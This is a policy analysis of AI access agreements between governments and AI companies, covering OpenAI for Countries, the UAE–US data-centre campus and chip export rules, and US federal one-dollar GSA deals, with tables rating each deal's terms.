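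A memorandum can also be precise without being binding. When OpenAI signed its memorandum in July 2025, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, called it "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees on data security, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. OpenAI's memorandum has no clause on data. Google's memorandum, signed five months later, bars the parties from processing personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. It also names the legal entity that signed and sets an end date. DSIT could have asked OpenAI for the same details.

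### Verdicts on the ten terms

A company's promise can qualify as "offered" here even if no court would enforce it. That the memoranda are voluntary still counts against them on guarantor, duration, suspension and remedy.

| Term | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Withheld | No company is legally answerable, though Google's text names Google LLC as the party |
| Beneficiary | Offered by Cohere and Google; vague for Anthropic and OpenAI | Cohere named the fellows on two programmes; Google named the AI Security Institute and, more loosely, UK scientists |
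| Service | Offered by Cohere and Google; vague for Anthropic and OpenAI | Cohere promised its latest models; Google promised its latest science tools, and its frontier models for testing |
| Quantity | Vague | No text gives a number of accounts, tokens or processors |
| Price | Vague | No text sets a price or promises free use |
| Duration | Withheld | Each supplier may stop at any time, including during Google's 36 months |
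| Conditions | Vague | No text sets out what users must do to keep their access |
| Suspension | Withheld | No text requires notice or limits the grounds for stopping |
| Remedy | Withheld | The recipient has no legal claim if supply stops |
| Publication | Offered | The government has published all four texts in full |

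## OpenAI for Countries: a company's standing offer to governments

Britain is one of at least fourteen countries in OpenAI for Countries, the company's partnership programme for governments. OpenAI published a general offer to governments before most of the deals existed, so readers can compare that offer with what particular countries received.

### The offer of May 2025

OpenAI (2025) introduced the programme as part of Stargate, its project to build very large data centres, which had begun in Texas. The offer had five elements.

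The first was help building data centres inside the partner country. OpenAI said these would keep the country's data under its control, create local industries and make it easier to customise AI. It did not say who would pay for the data centres or how much of their capacity the country could use.

The second element was to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens", adapted to the local language and culture. It was the only element that gave people the use of a model. OpenAI didn't specify which version of ChatGPT they would get, how much they could use it or what it would cost. People in most countries could already use ChatGPT for free, so the promise might add only the customisation.

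Third, OpenAI would keep improving the security of its models and the data centres that run them, which it would need to do anyway to protect its own property. Fourth, OpenAI and the partner would set up a national start-up fund and both contribute money to it. OpenAI did not specify the amounts.

In return, partner countries "would invest in expanding the global Stargate Project". In a paper on security published ten days later, OpenAI wrote that the programme included commitments to invest in Stargate "here in the U.S.", so a partner would help pay for American data centres. The UAE, the first partner, agreed to do so.

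OpenAI said it would do all of this "in coordination with the US government". It did not say whether American officials could block a partnership, but it was consulting the agencies that oversee export controls.

These terms included no price or quantity, so they were closer to an invitation to negotiate than to a legal offer that a government could simply have accepted.

### From ten planned partnerships to at least fourteen

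OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with countries or regions. Eight months later, its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) listed eleven partner countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

Each deal had a different structure, according to *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Estonia received a version of ChatGPT for schools, while the Irish partnership trained small businesses and company founders. In some countries the main partner was a company. OpenAI planned to reach German public agencies through the software firm SAP and its cloud subsidiary Delos, and its Australian project relied on the data-centre company NEXTDC. A country's place on the list therefore does not show that its government had signed an agreement for access.

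OpenAI had also changed its offer. In May 2025 it had looked for governments to invest alongside it, but by January 2026 it was mostly looking for governments that would spread the use of its products. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reported that George Osborne, a former British finance minister, would lead work with governments on AI infrastructure. A month later OpenAI added six kinds of help to the programme: education, health, skills, cybersecurity, disaster response and support for start-ups. None of these involves building a data centre or investing in Stargate. OpenAI now argued that countries were making too little use of the AI they already had.

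OpenAI was still considering data centres abroad. In September 2026 Osborne called Canada "an obvious place to look" for one, though BetaKit's *OpenAI managing director says Canada an “obvious place” for data centre* quotes him as saying the company had made no decision.

Singapore, Malta and Chile have joined since January 2026, bringing the total to at least fourteen by November. Counting Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago, which take part only in the programme's education branch, would raise the total to at least eighteen. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, claimed in December 2025 that the programme had worked with more than 50 countries and that 30 governments had expressed interest in joining, according to Newswav's *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI*. Those larger figures cover training, advice and enquiries as well as signed partnerships.

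### Singapore: S$300 million, mostly unexplained

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information said its memorandum with OpenAI represented "a commitment of more than S$300 million by OpenAI". The main project is an Applied AI Lab, the company's first outside the United States, with more than 200 technical posts "in the next few years". The staff will include forward-deployed engineers, who work with a customer's employees to build systems on OpenAI's models. OpenAI will also retrain mid-career software engineers, run workshops for teachers and advise start-ups.

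The ministry did not break down the S$300 million or say over how many years OpenAI would spend it. Salaries could account for most of it. If each of 200 engineers cost S$300,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), the lab's payroll would be S$60 million a year, enough to use up the whole sum in five years. Singapore would probably benefit from having the engineers, and outsiders could count them. But OpenAI could spend all the money without supplying a fixed amount of AI to anyone, and much of the engineers' work would be winning new customers for OpenAI.

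OpenAI's clearest promise of access is a small one, to provide Codex, its coding tool, for hands-on training in AIxTech, a national programme for technology professionals. For the wider public, the ministry promised "greater access to AI tools and expertise", but did not specify a model, an amount of use or an end date.

### Norway: a first customer that never signed

In Norway, OpenAI was supposed to buy computing capacity, which reverses the usual roles in an access deal. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a data centre near Narvik that Nscale would build and own jointly with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. The plan was for 230 megawatts of capacity, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", which did not commit it to renting anything. Nor was the announcement an agreement with the Norwegian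 state, since OpenAI had yet to "engage with government officials to explore opportunities for collaboration".

Norway still appeared in January 2026 among the countries that had "already established partnerships". In April, Microsoft rented the capacity at the Stargate Norway data center in place of OpenAI. OpenAI had held talks with Nscale but never reached a deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had wanted about half of the site, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). It now planned to get computing power in Norway through Microsoft, using part of the $250 billion it had already agreed to spend on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI told CNBC that it was "moving ahead" with its Norwegian plans.

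The building work is also behind the original schedule. Nscale (2026) said it would deliver more than 30,000 GPUs for Microsoft at Narvik in 2027. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported that the contractor had orders for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, also due in 2027. The site therefore looks unable to reach 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. Fenstad still calls OpenAI a customer of the data centre, which fits the April reports only if OpenAI rents its capacity there through Microsoft.

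Norway may have lost little access to AI when OpenAI failed to sign a lease for chips in Narvik. OpenAI could have used the chips to serve customers anywhere, and the lease would not by itself have given a Norwegian school or ministry a right to use a model. The part of the plan meant for Norwegians was priority access to computing capacity for start-ups and researchers. Aker and Nscale offered this, and said only that they would "work to provide" it.

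### Chile: access left for a later agreement

The Chilean memorandum, which OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026, does not commit either side to invest or buy, and access to technology would require a separate agreement. It covers the science ministry's administrative work, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Chile already had a national AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries. Only the science ministry leads this partnership, so its reach within the government is narrow for now.

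OpenAI expects a joint task force to draw up a first work plan, with milestones and measures of success for each activity. Britain's memorandum with OpenAI has nothing comparable. If the Chilean ministry publishes the plan, outsiders can check whether the training happened and how many officials took part.

Chile has risked very little by signing, and OpenAI has not publicly asked it to give up other suppliers. The memorandum may prove useful, but a ministry could not yet plan a service around it.

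### Model, volume and period

Some other partnerships are more specific. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, normally a paid subscription. The agreement specifies the product and what citizens pay, but OpenAI can change which models Plus subscribers receive. Estonia's schools have ChatGPT Edu, which is also a product rather than a specific model. In Australia, OpenAI said that a planned campus in Sydney would allow its "most advanced models to run securely onshore". Of the eleven descriptions in the January report, this one comes closest to naming a model tier, but it does not commit OpenAI to installing each new model there.

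The same report gives no number of user accounts or tokens, and no minimum period of supply, for any of the eleven countries. Its figures cover other commitments, such as the A$7 billion cost of the Sydney campus and the 1.5 million Australian workers to be trained.

The agreement with the clearest stated duration is one of four that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. It is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42, and covers the adoption of OpenAI's technology in government, business and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Both parties are companies, so a school or public agency may have no claim under the agreement. The published accounts do not give the exit terms.

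Abu Dhabi at least has a service in operation. Its food safety authority uses OpenAI's models to help officials check food imports against regulations that the government has made machine-readable. The models run on GPUs inside the UAE, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*.

The emirate may also have more influence over OpenAI than most partners do. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors when it signed the agreements. A company would be reluctant to cut off a government it hoped to raise money from. Infobae adds that the official statement did not give the value of any of the four contracts.

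### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI keeps control of its models even when they run in a partner's country. It says in its security paper that "no individual or entity" will gain access to its systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. OpenAI also assesses the risks of each new model before deployment, because some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". A partner could therefore have a data centre full of current chips and still not receive the newest model. OpenAI has a good reason for this rule, since someone could steal the weights from a poorly guarded site, but the rule makes it hard to promise partners a right to the latest model in advance.

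Other conditions limit what governments may do with the models and could protect citizens from their own government. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) bars uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction in every deployment, including the programme's. A government can ask for a version of ChatGPT that speaks the local language and follows the local curriculum, but localisation may not change "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the user must be told what kind of information is missing and why.

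OpenAI has a separate set of principles for police, military and intelligence work, under which it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or official oversight. It does not rule out military operations or work related to choosing targets. It gives priority to partners that share its values, but accepts that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For these allies, strategic alignment may count but should not decide the matter alone. OpenAI names no country here, but the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, is an obvious candidate.

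OpenAI may "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership" if a partner keeps acting against the principles. Few people would object if a government were using the models for persecution, but OpenAI writes the rules, decides whether a partner has broken them and can revise them later. The principles include no notice period or appeal. A treaty could keep the same prohibitions and give the decision to an independent body, which would protect citizens without leaving the supply to one company's judgment.

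### Benefits and dependence

Osborne (2026) argues in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that countries slow to adopt AI may fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". OpenAI's main evidence is that subscribers in leading countries use "thinking capabilities" three times as much per person as those in lagging countries, measured by the number of tokens that models produce while reasoning.

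The figure measures how heavily people use ChatGPT, but not whether they or their countries are better off. It also covers only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and OpenAI acknowledges that those in poorer countries may be unusually intensive users. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages though none was among the eleven partners, so people can evidently make heavy use of AI without a national partnership.

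The better argument for joining is practical help. A ministry may have money for software but nobody who knows how to fit it into a permit office, and OpenAI's engineers could provide that expertise. Rod Solaimani, who manages OpenAI's partnerships in the Middle East, said that giving employees AI tools helps them learn to build applications and could cut costs in the energy industry. He was describing his own company's product, and the Emirati state news agency WAM reported his remarks in *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026).

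Critics worry about dependence on a single supplier. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power spread among people who have access to AI, but does not present a range of competing providers as an alternative. The article is about OpenAI's general principles, but the point also applies to this programme. If a country's teachers train on ChatGPT, its start-ups build on OpenAI credits and its agencies rely on OpenAI's engineers, changing supplier will be slow and expensive.

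OpenAI also tells governments that only a few countries can develop frontier models and that most should adapt existing ones. That is probably sound economic advice. But a state that follows it gives up developing frontier models in practice, as it would under a treaty that required this, and gets no guarantee in return.

Governments can avoid depending on one supplier. The announcements for Singapore, Norway and Chile do not make OpenAI an exclusive supplier, and Britain signed memoranda with four developers. Governments can also ask for systems that work with more than one company's models, which is easiest before thousands of officials have built their routines around one product.

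Osborne told his Canadian audience that data centres are costly, long-term investments, so OpenAI needs to build them in stable places with a predictable future. A ministry that rebuilds its services around OpenAI's models has the same reason to want predictability from OpenAI.

### Verdicts on the ten terms

The verdicts cover the programme as a whole and note where a particular country did better.

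| Term | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Vague | The Singapore, Norway and Chile announcements make nobody answerable if access fails |
| Beneficiary | Offered in Estonia and Malta; vague in most other deals | Estonia's covers secondary schools and Malta's covers citizens; Chile's leaves eligibility for later |
| Service | Offered as named products in Estonia, Malta and Singapore; newer models withheld | OpenAI decides after a risk review whether a new model is suitable for a site |
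| Quantity | Vague | OpenAI's January 2026 list gives no number of accounts or tokens |
| Price | Offered in Malta; vague in most other deals | Maltese citizens pay nothing; Singapore's S$300 million is OpenAI's spending, not a price |
| Duration | Vague | Abu Dhabi has a five-year agreement, but its exit terms are not public |
| Conditions | Offered on use; withheld on eligibility | OpenAI publishes the uses it bars but keeps discretion over which governments qualify |
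| Suspension | Withheld for security work; vague elsewhere | OpenAI may suspend or end a security partnership, with no stated notice period |
| Remedy | Vague | The Singapore, Norway and Chile announcements mention no compensation or replacement supply |
| Publication | Offered in Britain; vague in Singapore, Norway and Chile | Britain published its memorandum in full; the other three are known from announcements |

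## The UAE campus: data centres, chips and reciprocal investment

The UAE agreed to help pay for data centres in the United States, and expected American chips and a very large data centre of its own in Abu Dhabi in return. If this kind of reciprocity makes a promise of access more dependable, the effect should be visible in this deal.

### Three arrangements with different parties

The UAE deal consists of a framework between governments, a series of export licences and an agreement between companies, though reports often describe it as a single agreement.

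The two governments announced the framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, on 15 May 2025 during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. According to the four-paragraph summary released by the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the US Commerce Department, the United States "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including a one-gigawatt data centre, and a joint working group will monitor progress. The two governments also agreed to protect technology under "a set of joint commitments", which the summary does not list. "Facilitate" is about as weak as "explore", since it does not commit the United States to a specific number of chips.

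Only the US government decides on the export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determines whether a seller such as Nvidia may ship advanced chips to a particular buyer, and on what conditions.

The company agreement covers Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the campus. OpenAI announced it a week after the framework, with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

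Most of the public detail on who will run the site comes from the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 will build the campus and operate it with several US companies. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, went further and said that "American companies will operate the data centers". The announcement does not name the legal owner of the buildings or the chips. It says the computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. An Emirati hospital would therefore normally use these computers as a cloud company's customer. It would share them with customers elsewhere, because the campus is meant to serve a region with nearly half the world's population.

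### The figures and what is running

Even officials mix up the campus and the cluster. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, describes Stargate UAE as a five-gigawatt project, so it is unclear whether the minister's figure of more than $30 billion covers the cluster or the whole campus. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) separates the two and reports that everything beyond the one-gigawatt cluster is still only planned.

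| Figure | What it measures | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigawatts | The whole UAE–US campus | Planned, and under revision |
| 1 gigawatt | Stargate UAE | Partly under construction |
| 200 megawatts | The first part of Stargate UAE | Due in 2026 |
| 500,000 chips a year | Possible imports by the UAE | Unnamed sources only |
| 35,000 chips | The most G42 could buy under its first authorisation | Authorised in November 2025; first batch delivered by May 2026 |

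Evidence from the site fits a first phase of 200 megawatts better than the 500 megawatts some officials give. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that in August an executive at Khazna Data Centers, which is building the campus, described two enclosed 100-megawatt buildings with equipment going in. He expected to hand over capacity to customers this year. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that 500 megawatts would come online by the end of the year, and the UAE Embassy in Washington gives the same number.

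In late October The National still listed the first 200 megawatts as expected this year, but said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. Abu Dhabi's food safety authority already uses OpenAI models running on chips somewhere in the UAE, but this doesn't show that Stargate UAE has opened.

The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. Iranian strikes hit two of Amazon's data centres in the country in March, The National reports, and a month later a video from Iran's military threatened Stargate. Such attacks can cut off a recipient's service even if every supplier keeps its commitments. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources, reports that the government was quietly redesigning the five-gigawatt project as a network of smaller sites, some underground, with air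 defences and duplicate power and cooling. The redesign will add expense because each extra site needs its own grid connection, and it may reduce performance because large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

### What the UAE gave in return

The UAE's clearest promise is to fund American data centres to match its own. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE will "invest in, build, or finance" US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If the one-gigawatt Stargate cluster is finished, the UAE should have funded at least a gigawatt of data centres in the United States. The White House set no deadline and did not say whether projects already planned would count.

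This promise is narrower than the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That pledge dates from March 2025, two months before the framework. It also covers energy, biotechnology and manufacturing, so counting all of it as given in exchange for chips would exaggerate what the UAE offered for them.

The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, meaning the transfer of chips or access to them to people excluded by US law. The two governments will tighten identity checks on customers who rent computing power. G42 is testing a cryptographic system that tracks every job on its clusters, so that US partners can see in real time who is using American chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official quoted by the UAE Embassy, described the system as voluntary. G42 could presumably stop using it,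 although that would alarm the officials who license its chips.

Some of these safeguards have a precedent in the $1.5 billion partnership that Microsoft and G42 announced in April 2024. An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement accompanied the deal and set binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Despite the agreement's title, the embassy says only that the two governments were closely consulted, not that they were parties. The assurances were mainly meant to satisfy American officials about how G42 would handle the technology, and the embassy mentions no matching assurance that G42 would continue to receive it.

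The 2025 bargain is similarly lopsided. An outsider could check whether the UAE had financed a gigawatt of American data centres, but could hardly tell whether the United States had "facilitated" enough.

Reciprocity can still protect a recipient if the exchange happens in stages. Suppose the UAE pays for 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States each time it receives chips for 200 megawatts at home. If the chips stop, it can stop paying and lose at most one instalment, whereas if it has paid for everything up front, it has nothing left to withhold. The published terms set out no such sequence. In practice, Washington seems to have used the link as leverage first. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) says the Commerce Department reportedly approved chip sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

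The UAE also has some leverage over OpenAI. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). However, the UAE's ambassador has said that his country is "all in on American tech" and is "not hedging", which may reassure American officials but weakens any threat to buy elsewhere. Few of the states that might forgo frontier AI under a treaty could offer investment on this scale.

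### From announcement to chips

Two days before the framework, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had written the rule to sort countries into tiers and limit how many advanced chips many of them, including the UAE, could buy. The department promised a replacement, but in July 2026 the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the administration no longer intended to issue one.

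After the Diffusion Rule ended, older rules still required a licence for each sale of chips to the UAE. In July 2025 The National (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that some in the White House wanted to examine the deal more closely. According to Just Security, officials in the State Department had concerns, possibly about G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei, and members of Congress warned about the UAE's wider relationship with China.

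The first large authorisation for G42 came on 19 November 2025, six months after the framework, according to the Middle East Institute (2026). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It gave the Saudi company Humain the same limit.

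Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. G42's authorisation would therefore cover half of Stargate's first 200 megawatts, or a tenth of the full cluster, if all the chips went there. US companies could fill the rest with their own chips. The authorisation was 7% of the 500,000 chips a year that Reuters' sources had mentioned, and about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 had reportedly sought for itself. Neither government had published a number, so the smaller authorisation did not break a published promise.

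Delivery took even longer. In May 2026, a year after the framework was announced, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that a first batch of chips had arrived but did not give its size.

The approvals also attracted suspicion. Just Security reports that the UAE's national security adviser had earlier paid about $500 million for a share of a cryptocurrency company set up by relatives of Trump and of his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing does not show that the investment influenced the licences, but it gives a later Congress or administration a reason to re-examine them, which makes the UAE's access less secure.

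### What the new export status secures

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of favoured destinations that includes many close US allies. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) credits the UAE's support for American security interests, including in the Iran war, and says the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

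In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS kept the UAE under its licence requirement for the most advanced chips and exempted only the recipients on a new list. It does not normally enforce that requirement against A:5 countries. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* describes this as a carve-out for advanced computing, and the text of the rule supports that reading. Some coverage nevertheless treated the rule as the end of chip licensing for the UAE. Just Security wrote of "near-unfettered access" and argued that G42 could now buy millions of chips.

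UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, are on the list with no expiry date. Their exemption does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are also listed indefinitely: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. G42 and its cloud business Core42 can also receive chips without a licence, but their exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

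To keep the exemption past that date, the two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, the UAE's leading AI company. If BIS means majority American ownership, G42 can best secure its supply by giving up majority Emirati ownership.

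The new status means that listed recipients, such as government agencies, no longer have to wait months for a licence. BIS also promises a decision within 30 days to companies that ask to join the list. But the status does not oblige Nvidia to sell chips or OpenAI to supply a model, and licence requirements aimed at particular uses and users still apply.

BIS can also reverse the change quickly, because export rules of this kind are exempt from the usual notice and public comment requirements. This one took effect on the day BIS announced it, and a future administration could remove G42, or the whole UAE government, from the list just as fast. Just Security suggests the decision may be vulnerable if relations or the leadership in Washington change.

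The exemption may weaken the safeguards that the UAE offered in exchange. The Commerce Department had attached its security and reporting conditions to particular licences, so a sale that needs no licence carries none. Just Security warns that Chinese users may now find it easier to reach chips in the UAE remotely. Morgan Lewis notes that the general ban on knowingly helping to divert chips remains in force, but this ban is a weaker check than regular reports from the buyer. If someone did divert chips on a large scale, Washington would probably tighten the rules for every recipient in the UAE.

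### "ChatGPT nationwide"

OpenAI promised to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" but did not specify a paid plan, price or start date. It said this would give people across the country "the ability to access OpenAI's technology", which they already had through free accounts.

Nothing in OpenAI's wording supports the reports by several news outlets that every UAE resident would receive ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription, for free. The rumour probably began because "enable nationwide" suggests something new, which a free subscription would have been. OpenAI's agreement with Malta a year later, by contrast, specified both the product and the price.

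OpenAI's later work in the UAE has mostly been with institutions. In November 2026 its regional policy lead told WAM, the state news agency, that the areas of cooperation were energy, government, investment and AI deployment. The four agreements he cited all involve Abu Dhabi entities. They may bring ChatGPT to many employees, but an employee's account ends with the job or the employer's contract, and the rest of the population gets nothing from it. There is no clear public evidence that OpenAI has delivered a national subscription, and since it never promised one, a resident who expected it has no grounds for complaint.

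### Control over a hosted model

As host, the UAE government can inspect the buildings, apply its own law to the people who work there, and cut off the electricity. The last of these is a considerable power because, by The National's figures, Stargate at its full gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity in a year as all the country's data centres do now. State-backed companies are building much of the new supply, including a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver a gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

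None of these powers would keep a model running. If OpenAI withdrew, the UAE would still have the buildings and perhaps the chips, but no right to the weights. Seizing the machines might not help, because the weights could be encrypted, and seizing them would almost certainly end the supply of new chips.

Cutting the power would also hurt the UAE, because it would idle a project that Emirati companies helped finance and frighten away other tenants. The threat could still be useful in a dispute over price or priority, since OpenAI would lose capacity that it could not quickly replace. A state that hosts a supplier's data centre therefore has more bargaining power than one that only buys subscriptions.

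The UAE has much more control over chips that its own agencies buy and run. The agencies could use them to run models with published weights, or Emirati models such as K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Under the new export status, government agencies can import chips for such a system without a licence. The models might be weaker than OpenAI's best, but OpenAI could not switch them off. For a state worried about losing access, a modest government cluster could be more useful than a far larger campus reserved for American cloud companies.

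### Verdicts on the ten terms

The verdicts cover all three arrangements, and the table notes where they differ.

| Term | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Vague | No published text makes a company or government answerable if chips or services fail to arrive |
| Beneficiary | Offered for chips; vague for ChatGPT | BIS lists the recipients by name or category; OpenAI refers only to "people across the country" |
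| Service | Offered for chips; vague for models | The export rule specifies classes of chip; OpenAI names ChatGPT but no plan or version |
| Quantity | Vague | The 35,000 chips are a maximum, and the gigawatts do not show how much Emirati users will get |
| Price | Offered by the UAE as investment; vague for services | The UAE promised to match its data centres in the United States; OpenAI published no price for ChatGPT |
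| Duration | Vague | OpenAI gave no minimum period of service; the chip exemption for G42 and Core42 lapses in April 2027 |
| Conditions | Offered in outline | The UAE accepted matching investment and protection against diversion, but the joint commitments are not itemised |
| Suspension | Withheld for chips; vague for models | BIS can change the list without advance notice; OpenAI's announcement has no suspension terms |
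| Remedy | Vague | The framework summary and OpenAI's announcement mention no compensation or replacement supply |
| Publication | Offered for the 2026 export rule; vague for the rest | The rule is public in full; the framework is known from a summary and Stargate UAE from announcements |

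## US federal deals at one dollar and what followed

The UAE is paying for access partly by financing American data centres, while US federal agencies got OpenAI's enterprise product for one dollar. The federal deals have clear prices and end dates, which most of the agreements with foreign governments lack, so they are the best test of how much a stated price and duration protect the buyer.

### The offers of August 2025

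The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other US agencies. Under its OneGov strategy, which began in April 2025, it bargains with each technology company once for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to any participating federal agency at $1 for a year. OpenAI also promised unlimited use of its advanced models for "an additional 60 day period", which implies that it would limit their use the rest of the time.

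GSA had listed ChatGPT Enterprise at $191 per user a year, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year at that price. Under the deal, it paid $1 regardless of how many users it had.

Anthropic followed on 12 August, when GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Claude models "for just $1". Later press reports give the price as $1 per user, which would come to $1,000 for an agency with 1,000 users. The reseller Carahsoft told agencies that the price covered Anthropic's frontier models "with continuous updates as new capabilities are released". Few access deals include such a plain commitment to newer models, but this one expired after 10 August 2026.

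Google charged $0.47 per agency for a package called Gemini for Government, an offer GSA (2025) described as valid through 2026. Two smaller suppliers charge less, with Elon Musk's company xAI charging $0.42 per agency for its Grok models and the search company Perplexity charging $0.25.

### What happened when the offers ran out

Anthropic's offer continued past its first end date through short extensions. By September 2026 it was due to end on the 30th. FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* then reported that GSA's website had moved the date to 31 October. GSA announced the replacement on 27 October, four days before the old price lapsed. Google's end date also changed. Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* gave it as 30 September, FedScoop later reported 15 November, and GSA now lists February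 2027.

OpenAI's deal was the first to be replaced. In September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement that would run from 1 October to the end of 2028. OpenAI replaced the nominal fee with per-token charges at half its normal price, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. Anthropic's new terms are similar, with a 40% discount. GSA gave no end date when it announced them, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, but GSA's online catalogue now lists one.

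The table uses the catalogue, GSA's *Buy SI*, as it stood on 25 November 2026. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.)

| Supplier | Nominal offer | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off metered use until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, reported later as $1 per user | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
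| Google | $0.47 per agency | Nominal price until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Nominal price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Nominal price until March 2027 |

The new metered agreements also cover far more buyers, because state, local and tribal governments can use them. The one-dollar offers were for the federal government. On 4 December OpenAI announced a statewide agreement with California on much the same terms: half-price usage, no monthly fee per user and no minimum number of users. The company's statement is in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access* (2026).

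No agency lost access to ChatGPT or Claude because a nominal-price offer expired. But GSA and the suppliers agreed on what would replace each offer only weeks or days before it ended. OpenAI's metered prices took effect on the first day of the federal fiscal year. Agencies normally prepare budget requests more than a year ahead, so few can have budgeted for them.

### Who pays when use grows

Under a flat price, the supplier pays for any growth in use. If an agency's staff sent ChatGPT ten times as many questions in the spring as in the autumn, OpenAI had to pay for the extra computing and the agency still owed $1. Under metered pricing, the agency would pay for the extra computing.

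Suppose an agency of 1,000 people uses tokens with a list price of $240,000 a year. At half price it pays $120,000, which is less than the $191,000 it would have paid for subscriptions before OneGov. Then the staff start using agents, which work through long tasks on their own and use many more tokens. If token use rises fivefold, the bill rises to $600,000. The metered deal costs more than the old subscriptions once use exceeds $382 per person a year at list prices.

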